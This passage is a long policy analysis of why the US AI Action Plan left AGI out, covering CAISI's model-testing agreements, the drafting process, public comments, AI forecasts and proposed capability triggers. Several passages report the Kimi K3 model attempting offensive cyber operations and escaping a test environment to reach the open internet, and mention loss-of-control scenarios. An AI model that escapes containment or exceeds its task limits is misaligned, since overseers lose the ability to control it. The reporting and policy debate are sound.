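According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements let CAISI test models before their release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often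 supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models were capable of, including things they would normally refuse to do.

This is probably the plan's most substantial safety measure in practice, but outsiders can see little of it. As The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported, the department took down the page about the three new agreements. The main evaluations that CAISI has published are about Chinese models:

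- DeepSeek's models, September 30, 2025. CAISI found significant security vulnerabilities, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator, recalled in a letter to the White House.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 1, 2026.
- GLM-5.2, July 17, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier. NIST (2026) noted that users who run such an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.
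- Kimi K3, July 2026, with Britain's AI Security Institute. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests, according to a letter by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China.

Khanna's letter also shows why testing a model's abilities may not be enough. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. A researcher described the model as "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". The July evaluation had found that the model would attempt cyber operations, but the escape also involved the model's tendency to exceed the limits of its task.

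CAISI has since become less able to publish and plan. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause public reports while the administration carried out a new order on AI security, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order moved decisions about dangerous cyber abilities into a classified process. Two of the evaluations above still came out in July, so the pause was not complete. But by November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

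The same report puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director lasted four days in April, the next resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Former officials said its staff had recently started reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, while others thought the change might bring the center more influence and money.

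The administration has renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST says the center's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate can cover other risks, since these are only examples. Testers can already demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but the worst forms of loss of control concern future systems and are hard to demonstrate before they happen. A center with this mandate and $10 million is unlikely to put those risks first.

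#### The research plan and the other measures

The White House also wanted a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to prioritize interpretability and control. OSTP had asked for public comments on the strategic plan in April and May 2025, before the Action Plan came out. It was supposed to guide federal research over the next three to five years, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). As of early December 2026, OSTP does not appear to have published it. MeriTalk reported that the White House promised investment in AI interpretability and security in a memo on research priorities, but such memos are much shorter than a multi-year strategy.

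In July 2026, NIST announced a platform to grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The Wilson Center found that the National Science Foundation had funded testbeds in farming, transportation and disaster response. The center could not tell from the public record how agencies use CAISI's findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

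The government has made less progress on biosecurity. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded life scientists are already supposed to buy from suppliers that attest to screening. The Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement the plan called for, and no sign of the system for sharing data about suspicious customers, although some of the work may not be public.

There is also little public evidence about whether the government has carried out the plan's recommendations on incident response. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, had looked forward to seeing it do so. In November 2025, CNAS still said the government had to strengthen its readiness to contain a serious AI incident.

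### Does the plan address the risk without naming it?

The best evidence that the plan addresses loss of control is AI Forge, a DARPA roadmap based partly on the plan and on conversations with the people who wrote it. The roadmap covers deception, unintended goals and human control over more capable systems. Most of these problems also concern researchers who worry about loss of control. On this reading, the White House funded the right work but described it in defense terms.

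But the roadmap is weaker evidence about the plan than it seems, because the two are ten months apart and the eight companies and many agencies that helped choose the roadmap's problems had their own concerns. The Action Plan's wording allowed research on loss of control but didn't call for it, and would have fit a program about faulty sensors and confused chatbots equally well.

The White House could have written all six passages almost the same way if AI could never act against its operators and the only dangers were unreliable software and malicious people. Militaries would still want predictable systems, CAISI would still test AI models for weapons risks, and DNA suppliers would still screen their customers. The text therefore gives little reason to think that the risk of AI acting on its own shaped these measures.

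The plan addresses one part of the problem, that nobody yet knows how to understand and control very capable models. But it leaves companies to decide what to do in the meantime, and whether to use any solution researchers find, such as a reliable test for hidden goals that an AI Forge team might develop in 2027. The White House could have recommended that agencies buy only from developers who use the best available tests of this kind, but it recommended such a condition for political bias and not for control.

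## Why did the drafters leave AGI out?

The drafters left AGI out even though they had heard about it. AI companies and campaign groups had written to the White House months before it published the plan, saying that AGI might arrive during Trump's term. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, expected very powerful AI between 2027 and 2030. He has since given several reasons for leaving AGI out, but other people also shaped the text and may have had different reasons.

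### What the public comments said

In early 2025, OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain. It received over 10,000 comments by the March 15 deadline, according to the White House (2025). Just Security lists OpenAI, Google, Georgetown's CSET and an alliance of news publishers among the respondents. Hollywood actors and dairy farmers' groups also wrote in, so AGI was one subject among many.

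At least four respondents discussed how close such AI was. Anthropic (2025) wrote to OSTP on March 6, and Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote a week later. On March 14, ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, submitted *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, submitted *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025).

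| Respondent | Type of AI | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on a task for weeks | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| OpenAI (Lehane) | AGI, without a definition | No date, though the US industry "approaches" it |
| ControlAI | AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | Potentially in two to four years, so between 2027 and 2029 |
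| Foundation for American Innovation | Weak AGI, which could do much of the work people do at a computer | As early as 2026 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Strong AGI, including robots that could build a car from written instructions | 2030 |

Anthropic told OSTP that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". Its submission said such systems "could" emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, while its website said the company "expects" them then. OpenAI was vaguer, and the only year Lehane gave in connection with AGI was 2030. He was not forecasting AGI, but giving the date by which he said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States.

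The respondents wanted very different things. ControlAI compared AGI to a doomsday machine and asked for a regulator that would ban superintelligence and license the training of any model above 10^25 operations. Biden had only required companies to report, and at a threshold ten times higher. The Future of Life Institute wanted a moratorium on AI that might escape human control. Its submission, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), also called for mandatory off-switches that would stop a dangerous system automatically and that only a human could reset.

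Both groups tried to appeal to a Republican White House. Van Beek, who had advised Senator John Thune for 20 years, presented the moratorium as a way to keep the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI. ControlAI suggested that Trump negotiate an international AI agreement, which it said could be the biggest deal in human history.

The Foundation for American Innovation is the most useful comparison because it shared the administration's goals, including faster permits and American dominance, and still discussed AGI openly. It wrote that "with AGI in sight", the government should monitor frontier models in real time. Several of its proposals resemble parts of the Action Plan, including robotic laboratories, government tests of Chinese models and a study of ways to verify where chips are. The plan does not include its proposal to revive Biden's reporting requirement with thresholds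 based on what a model can do.

Something similar happened to Anthropic's submission. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected what it had told OSTP. The White House evidently accepted advice from people who expected AGI soon but did not repeat their forecasts.

### How Ball drafted the plan

OSTP received the lead role in Trump's first days back in office. Ball said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview published soon after he left the government, that he "held the pen" for most of the process, which in government means controlling the text and choosing between conflicting comments on it.

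Ball worked at OSTP for only four months, until August 2025, but by late April the draft was already about 75% similar to the final version. He could work quickly because he had done most of his research before he joined. He found many of the public comments useful, particularly some very specific ones about supplying data centers with power.

Ball then spent about two and a half months working with the agencies. Normally, the White House shares a whole draft with every agency that has a stake in it. Ball instead sent each agency the passages that concerned it, which turned the review into 20 to 40 separate negotiations. If one of five recommendations under a heading named an agency, that agency received all five. The Commerce Department saw nearly the whole plan because its name came up so often. The other agencies got the full text at the last minute, and Ball still asked them to approve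 only their own parts.

Ball wanted to prevent leaks and keep officials from commenting on subjects outside their work. In an August 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said a wider review would probably have "squashed" a lot of good ideas.

Offices within the White House had more influence than the agencies. They received the complete draft about a month before publication and could comment on all of it. Most agencies would not have had to approve a sentence about AGI in the introduction, so any objection to including a forecast probably came from inside the White House.

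It's also possible that nobody objected because Ball never wrote such a sentence. He told Statecraft that he used AI to simulate agencies' reactions before sending them anything, and that White House staff had to be able to anticipate the president's view on questions the president had never discussed. A drafter who works this way drops some ideas before anyone else sees them.

Ball was not the only author. CSET lists the three officials who signed the plan as its authors, and a biography on the Milken Institute website calls Sriram Krishnan "a key architect" of it.

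### Ball's explanation

Ball gave his fullest account in June 2026, in the Cognitive Revolution interview where he announced he was joining OpenAI. He said that little about AI's progress had surprised him, but that Washington "wasn't living in that world" when he wrote the plan. He therefore wrote it both for officials as they were in 2025 and for the same officials a little later, once they were 30% or 50% more "AGI pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously). He hoped they would then reread the plan and understand it differently.

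He also explained why the plan says so little about AI governance, by which he meant how to handle the risks of advanced AI:

- The administration had a "tough Overton window" at the time. The Overton window is the range of ideas that people in a given setting consider acceptable to discuss.
- Much of what he would have proposed ideally needed new laws, and the plan was supposed to cover only what the executive branch could do by itself.

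Looking back, he would have been more explicit about AI agents with very general abilities. He would also have liked more advice for the time when "things will get scary", including how not to panic.

The second reason explains less than the first. The president would need Congress to create a licensing agency like the one ControlAI wanted, but he could have published a forecast without a new law. He also could have required reports from AI developers without one, as Biden had done.

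Individual phrases in Ball's quotes may be slightly wrong, because the podcast's transcript is machine-made and contains errors, such as "Casey" for CAISI. The podcast's written summary does confirm the main point about future readers. Ball also said his reasoning "would've been" the Overton window and the need for legislation, which sounds more like a reconstruction than a clear memory of a decision.

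In the August 2025 interview, which was closer to the events, Ball stressed other reasons. He called AGI "so nebulous as a concept" and said that true AGI would need to learn as flexibly as a human, from as few examples. He doubted that this was especially close. He expected a "Cognitive Boeing 737" between 2027 and 2030. An airplane uses far more energy than a bird and can't land on a branch, but it is still extremely useful, and he thought AI would surpass people in a similarly uneven way.

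He also told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan was a concrete to-do list, and that the White House should not pretend to have answers to unanswerable questions about AI's long-term effects. He said the plan's hidden message was that American institutions can adapt to AI and that the country can find solutions that benefit everyone.

The two accounts are compatible, since a drafter can find a term too vague and also know that colleagues would dislike it. But the claim that the drafters were writing for future readers makes them look better in hindsight, because by June 2026 AI had advanced much as Ball says he expected. The best support for that claim within the plan is the emergency compute clause, whose plain wording Ball says hid a much more dramatic idea.

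Even if Ball remembers everything accurately, he can report what he intended and what people said to him, but not whether Sacks or Rubio read the compute clause as he did, or why they were content to sign a plan that didn't mention AGI. The comments White House offices made on the full draft would be better evidence.

### Did senior officials expect AGI?

The simplest alternative is that the officials in charge did not believe AGI was near. Sacks wrote a long post on August 9, 2025, two and a half weeks after the plan came out, that began "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it. According to Sacks, those narratives predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave all others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He gave three observations against this:

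- The leading models performed about equally well on benchmarks.
- Companies kept overtaking each other with new versions.
- Models were specializing, for example in coding or mathematics, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

Fortune (2025) placed him between Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in the debate about AI's future.

The post is good evidence that Sacks rejected one story about AGI, but weaker evidence that he thought AGI was far off. Someone who expected five companies to reach AGI gradually and at about the same time could agree with each of his observations. He also wrote that progress was strong, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

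His argument also has a gap. In the scenario ControlAI described to OSTP, humans lose control once companies hand AI research over to AI systems. Close competition before that point doesn't show that competition will stay close afterward.

Krishnan left AGI out of his view of the race for a different reason. He measured success by market share, so he had little need to mention AGI, whatever he expected from the technology.

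Ball described the administration as divided. In August 2025 he said that "a good number" of officials were convinced AI would be transformative, while a good number thought it would "peter out" or was hype. He could not estimate the proportions because he had mostly worked with the first group. When the podcast's host asked whether planning relied on explicit timelines, Ball pointed to the end of Trump's term in January 2029, which he called the one timeline everyone was certain of. That date happened to match many AGI forecasts and the years 2028 to 2030 that officials used when planning power for data centers. If believers and skeptics would both have chosen those years, the drafters could write the plan without settling their disagreement about AGI.

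### Did AGI divide Trump's supporters?

The second alternative is that AGI was politically awkward, whether or not officials believed in it. In The Cognitive Revolution's August interview, Ball described a broad coalition with different views on AI. Some wanted as little regulation as possible. Others worried about what chatbots were doing to children, or distrusted the technology companies, which they accused of censoring conservatives on social media.

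An AGI forecast could have upset both groups by strengthening the case for regulation, which the first opposed, and confirming the second's fear of what the companies were building. Ball said that telling skeptics that in ten years AI would be the foundation of everything they did often made them more worried. A forecast would also have been hard to reconcile with the plan's promise that AI would complement workers, not replace them.

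The subject also had the wrong associations for many people on the right. Until recently, according to Ball, many of them had dismissed loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff" or "EA stuff". EA, or effective altruism, is a charitable movement in which many people worry about extreme risks from AI. Ball thought this was changing, partly because conservatives who worried about biased models had begun to ask how anyone can know what values a model has. But hostility remained. In November 2025, Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

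This explanation fits both the "tough Overton window" and how Ball worked. He told Statecraft that a policy writer should look for proposals that get "different people rowing in the same direction". Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who only wants more factories would both find more power plants useful, and they can agree on them without discussing AGI.

Most of the evidence for a political motive is still about the general mood. Ball didn't describe an argument over whether to mention AGI, and he rejected the idea that the right was split into hostile factions. Sacks made his November remark almost four months after the plan came out, so it shows only that the mood lasted.

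### Was a near-term plan the wrong place for AGI?

The document's form also discouraged speculation. Ball told Statecraft that he wanted recommendations agencies could act on with the powers and budgets they already had. He thought most government AI strategies only say that the technology is important and has risks. Trump's instruction was equally practical. Ball summarized the objective as American dominance in AI, "Period."

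Ball also left some items vague because he could not work them out in three months, and he dropped a section on farming because he was not confident enough about what to recommend. He said in 2026 that with two more months he would have tied the plan's many objectives into a single strategy. That strategy would have been the natural place to explain what kind of AI the government was preparing for.

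This explains why the plan contains no policies for the 2030s, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving out AGI altogether, because several respondents thought AGI was near. Lehane's letter to OSTP was also mostly practical proposals, yet it mentioned AGI in the first paragraph. The plan's own introduction is not cautious either, since it promises an industrial revolution.

The term's vagueness doesn't fully explain the omission either. Anthropic also avoided the word AGI, but it listed the abilities it expected "powerful AI" to have. Ball could have done the same for his "Cognitive Boeing 737."

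### Was the silence meant to keep options open?

If the White House had predicted AGI by 2028 and been wrong, critics could have dismissed the measures it justified with that forecast. Because the plan gives no date, officials who disagreed about AGI could carry out the same recommendations, and later officials could interpret them more ambitiously. For instance, the plan's proposal to test frontier models doesn't depend on when those models will match human experts.

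Ball's remarks about future readers are the main evidence that he wanted this flexibility. But the Foundation for American Innovation reported AGI forecasts, noted that experts disagreed about the risks, and recommended policies that would work in "a wide range of possible scenarios". The White House could have done the same without committing itself to a date, which suggests that flexibility was at most part of the reason, and that the political mood or disbelief also played a role.

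These motives could easily have worked together, because leaving AGI out was much easier than putting it in. Ball would have had to write a forecast and get it past both the White House offices that reviewed the full draft and three senior officials. But they didn't need to agree on a reason for leaving it out. Sacks could consider a rapid take-off disproved, Krishnan could care mainly about market share, and Ball could expect transformative AI by 2030, and all of them could still accept the same text.

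## Was it a mistake to leave AGI out?

In July 2025, the White House had good reasons not to predict when AGI would arrive. It had weaker reasons for not saying what the government would do if AI became far more capable, since it could have described a response without defining AGI or giving a date. Most early commentators, including many who worry about extreme risks, cared more about the plan's recommendations than about whether it mentioned AGI.

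### Why many safety advocates liked the plan

Safety advocates had feared a plan that did not even mention the risks. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* described expectations as "rock bottom" and reported that almost everyone its author had spoken to that week was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with a lot of it.

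They liked the plan's recommendations on interpretability and control research, a continuing role for CAISI, location checks on chips, and DNA screening. It also helped that the plan did not propose a full moratorium on state AI laws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* listed eight of the plan's headings as relevant to safety and called the focus on safety "surprisingly strong". The nonprofit had several concerns, including that exporting the full technology stack could spread dangerous abilities to malicious actors, but it did not list the absence of AGI among them.

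In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz went through the plan item by item and tried to explain why it was welcomed both by people who worry about AI risk and by people who don't. The worried judged the plan by its actions, he wrote, while many of the others judged it by its defiant tone. The worried had also lowered their expectations of the administration, he added, and for the time being both groups wanted much the same things, such as more electricity, wider adoption and systems reliable enough to use.

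Praise of this kind shows that the plan was better than advocates had feared, which is a low standard. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called parts of it a "step in the right direction" but also a "missed opportunity" to talk explicitly about loss of control, and "at best a start".

Many of the plan's harsher critics focused on issues other than AGI. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) accused the White House of ignoring well-documented harms to people and the environment. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* objected to the loss of protections against discrimination, though it credited the work on evaluations and interpretability. Congressional Democrats mentioned AGI once, in a statement that mostly attacked the order on "woke AI" and the pressure on state laws.

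### The case for leaving AGI out

A week after the plan came out, CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) called leaving AGI out "a good thing". The commentary argues that AGI has no clear definition. Most attempts describe a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks, and imply profound upheaval once AI crosses that line. The line may interest people in the industry, but it is arbitrary and so does not help a government decide how to develop and deploy AI. The commentary adds that talk of imminent AGI makes students, parents and teachers anxious, which brings the AI companies more users, data and revenue.

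The point about definitions is sound. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence to a new, superintelligent form of life. Two officials who expect "AGI by 2030" could therefore be preparing for completely different things. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* warned policymakers that the term is contested and urged them to be especially suspicious when companies promote policies built around it.

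The point about revenue is weaker. Companies gain when people believe AGI is near, which is a reason to check their forecasts against other evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

CNAS wanted policy to be based on evidence about how people deploy and adopt AI. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reported that two analysts made a similar case in Foreign Policy that September. They thought Washington and Silicon Valley were entranced by superintelligent AI while China focused on steady progress and widespread use, especially in robotics. Their argument supports the plan's emphasis on adoption, but it is a poor reason to ignore AGI, because a government can promote today's AI in hospitals and also prepare for more powerful systems.

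Another argument against including dates is that a failed forecast can discredit even sensible policies that relied on it. Forecasts of advanced AI also change quickly, and a president who issued corrections as often as forecasters do would soon lose credibility. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for AI that can fully automate coding from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

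### The case against leaving it out

Some critics otherwise approved of the plan. In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Pethokoukis (2025) agreed that comprehensive regulation was the wrong approach. But he worried that leaving AGI out of the plan left the country vulnerable to machines that might one day outthink their creators and act against their wishes. He wrote that the chance of this was "likely not zero", so officials should discuss it.

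As an example of what was missing, Pethokoukis pointed to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a Center for AI Safety paper that warns of arms races, sabotage and catastrophic failure. It proposes a form of deterrence in which a country that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It also calls for tighter controls on compute, oversight of data centers and rigorous testing of whether AI systems do what people intend.

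Leaving AGI out does the most damage to the deterrence part of that proposal. A threat works only if the other side knows what would trigger it, so a government that wants to deter superintelligence projects has to say which projects it means. Deterrence also conflicts with the plan's stated goal, because a country that openly seeks "unchallenged" dominance is announcing the kind of project its rivals would want to stop. Threats of sabotage could also provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent. The White House could more easily have adopted the proposals on testing and oversight.

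In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the law professors Martin and Kelly make a more fundamental objection. They rely on the precautionary principle, which says that governments should act to reduce the risk of an enormous harm even if they are unsure how likely it is. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2050. Even a low probability of harm justifies action, because an AGI with its own goals and internet access could threaten everyone.

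Martin and Kelly proposed a treaty limited to this one danger. It would bind governments to rules on the conditions under which developers build frontier models, and require reporting and verification. They compared the most secure of these conditions to the laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens. The countries leading in AI could start among themselves and let others join later. Martin and Kelly admitted that AI would be much harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, but noted that 189 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has arguably reduced the danger of such weapons despite weak enforcement.

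Their argument avoids the problem of dates, but it doesn't establish how much precaution is enough. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.9%. The measure is worth up to 0.1% of the disaster's cost. If that cost is $100 trillion, the measure is worth up to $100 billion, enough to justify a large testing program but perhaps not a long halt to AI development. Supporters of the race can use the same principle to argue for going faster if they think Chinese control of advanced AI would be a catastrophe, even without knowing how likely it is.

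Martin and Kelly also exaggerated what the plan does. They wrote that it requires officials to identify and repeal all federal and state rules that hinder AI development. The White House recommended repealing federal rules that "unnecessarily" hinder AI development and using federal funding to pressure states.

### Can a plan prepare for something it does not name?

Mowshowitz thought the drafters meant the plan to prepare the country for AGI "without explaining that it is doing this". This can work for general abilities. A CAISI scientist who learns to test models for hacking skills will be useful whether or not anyone has told her that AGI is coming, and so will an incident response team.

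Leaving AGI out works less well for decisions about scale and timing. An official who expects chatbots to fail occasionally will plan a much smaller response team than one who expects thousands of AI agents to copy themselves across the internet. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, sent most agencies only the passages that concerned them, so officials had little chance of learning that he expected very powerful AI by 2030. Mowshowitz saw this effect in the plan's security standards, which might seem inadequate to anyone who thought AGI was likely in 2028.

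Not discussing a subject can also keep it off the agenda. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall recalled that some people had considered it dangerous to discuss AGI because this might speed up its development. He argued that, as a result, many in Washington were unaware that AGI might come soon or dismissed the idea. By July 2025, this was no longer true of everyone. Transformer quoted Republican Representative Nancy Mace as saying that some estimates put the "singularity" 1,000 days away.

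But a government can mention AGI without preparing for it. The same issue of Transformer quoted the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, calling AGI "pretty amazing" and predicting that it would come "quicker than we think". The benefits he then listed were modest. The writer Harry Law concluded from similar remarks by another minister that Britain was not acting as though AGI might be five years away. Adding a paragraph about AGI to the White House's plan, with no other changes, would have made it more candid but hardly safer.

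### How the 2025 arguments look in late 2026

AI has improved faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. CNAS was right to be wary of company leaders' incentives, but believing their forecasts in 2025 would have brought someone closer to the truth than ignoring them.

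The evaluation nonprofit METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

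Models are much weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for Epoch AI's employees.

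*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time-horizon charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would be only about 18 months behind the charts. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

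This unevenness supports CNAS on the definition of AGI. A model that can finish a programming task that takes a person 27 hours, but can't design a useful test, is hard to classify as either AGI or not AGI. The unevenness gives less support to the claim that AGI was a distraction, because the tasks models do best include programming, which AI companies need to build better AI.

Much of the recent change in timelines comes from a study of that possibility, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main finding, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted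 for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than trade it for a team of the world's best. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

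These forecasts come from a small group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, and the study that influenced them most covers only one company. Still, they make it hard to argue that AGI during Trump's term is too unlikely for a national plan to consider. They also strengthen the case against naming a date, since anyone who adopted the group's forecast in August would have had to replace it in November.

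### Would a range or a trigger have been better?

The White House could have published a probability range without predicting a specific year, such as a 20% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 60% chance by 2040. Or it could have written *conditional triggers*, rules for what the government will do once AI reaches a measurable level of ability.

| Option | Does it need a definition of AGI? | What if the forecast is wrong? | Does it tell officials when to act? |
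|---|---|---|---|
| Single date | Yes | Critics can use it against the whole plan | Only by the calendar |
| Probability range | Yes | Officials can revise it with less embarrassment | No |
| Capability trigger | No | It does not rely on a forecast | Yes, if the test is good |

A range deals with the risk of a failed forecast but not with CNAS's objection, because people still have to agree on what the probabilities refer to. A trigger deals with both problems. The United States already uses triggers in economic policy. When a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, workers there can get extra weeks of unemployment benefits, and nobody has to define or predict a recession first.

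AI companies were using triggers when the White House published its plan. That same month, OpenAI rated its new ChatGPT agent a "high" biological and chemical risk, according to the Center for AI Safety. Under the company's rules, this rating means a system could give non-experts meaningful help in creating known threats. The rating led OpenAI to activate safeguards such as constant monitoring. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also added protections to new models in 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that the companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models were dangerous.

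A trigger needs a good measure. Time horizon is a tempting choice because METR publishes it regularly, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows which horizon would mean that AI can fully automate coding, or whether any finite one would. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although it barely changes the doubling time. At METR's rate of growth, that is 1.2 doublings, so a trigger based on time horizon could go off a little over four months early or late, a much smaller error than most forecasts of AGI allow for.

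### An example of a conditional trigger

Anthropic's policy includes a trigger for the speed of AI research, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The trigger has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly result from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

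The White House could have recommended a public version in July 2025. If CAISI found that a developer met both conditions, the developer would have to report monthly on its training runs and internal use of AI, and the Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether further safeguards were necessary. METR's findings on Anthropic show how this might have worked in November 2026.

1. METR compares current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and estimates that it is 2 times as fast. This just meets the first condition.
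2. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This meets the second condition, which only asks whether AI is a plausible cause.
3. The monthly reports begin, and the department starts its 60-day review.

Whether the rule would have taken effect depends on how officials treat uncertainty. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below 2, so the rule would not have taken effect if it required near certainty of a doubling. It would have taken effect if officials only had to be unable to rule out a doubling, which is the approach the companies took with biological weapons.

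The wording about causes matters just as much. If AI had to double the speed of research by itself, it would fall short, because its share would be about 2^0.8, or 1.74 times, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's report. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold under the actual wording. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

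For a government trigger to work, CAISI would also need the right to see companies' confidential evidence before the trigger was met, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by refusing to share the data. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Biden's reporting requirement had relied on an existing law, so the White House might not have needed a new one to give CAISI at least some of this access.

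### What the omission costs if AGI comes early or late

If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the government will have lost most of its time to prepare because the plan left AGI out. A trigger would have let officials write a safety rule in advance and bring it into force within weeks. They would also have settled the most contentious questions, such as who may inspect a company's models, before a crisis made everyone hurry.

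If AGI arrives in 2040 or later, leaving it out of the 2025 plan will have done very little harm. Later administrations would have time to write better plans, and a prominent forecast of imminent AGI might have led to expensive rules for systems that did not exist. A trigger would have taken some staff time and then gone unused. The possible harm from leaving AGI out is much larger if it arrives early, so the White House should probably have included a few triggers even if it thought early AGI unlikely.

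A badly chosen trigger could burden a company that poses no unusual danger, or reassure officials who are watching the wrong ability. Testing only for ability can also miss a dangerous tendency, as Kimi K3's escape from its test environment showed. The White House would have had to let CAISI revise the thresholds as it learned more, and give officials the power to act on a serious incident even if no threshold had been reached.

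## Did the approach hold when far more capable models arrived?

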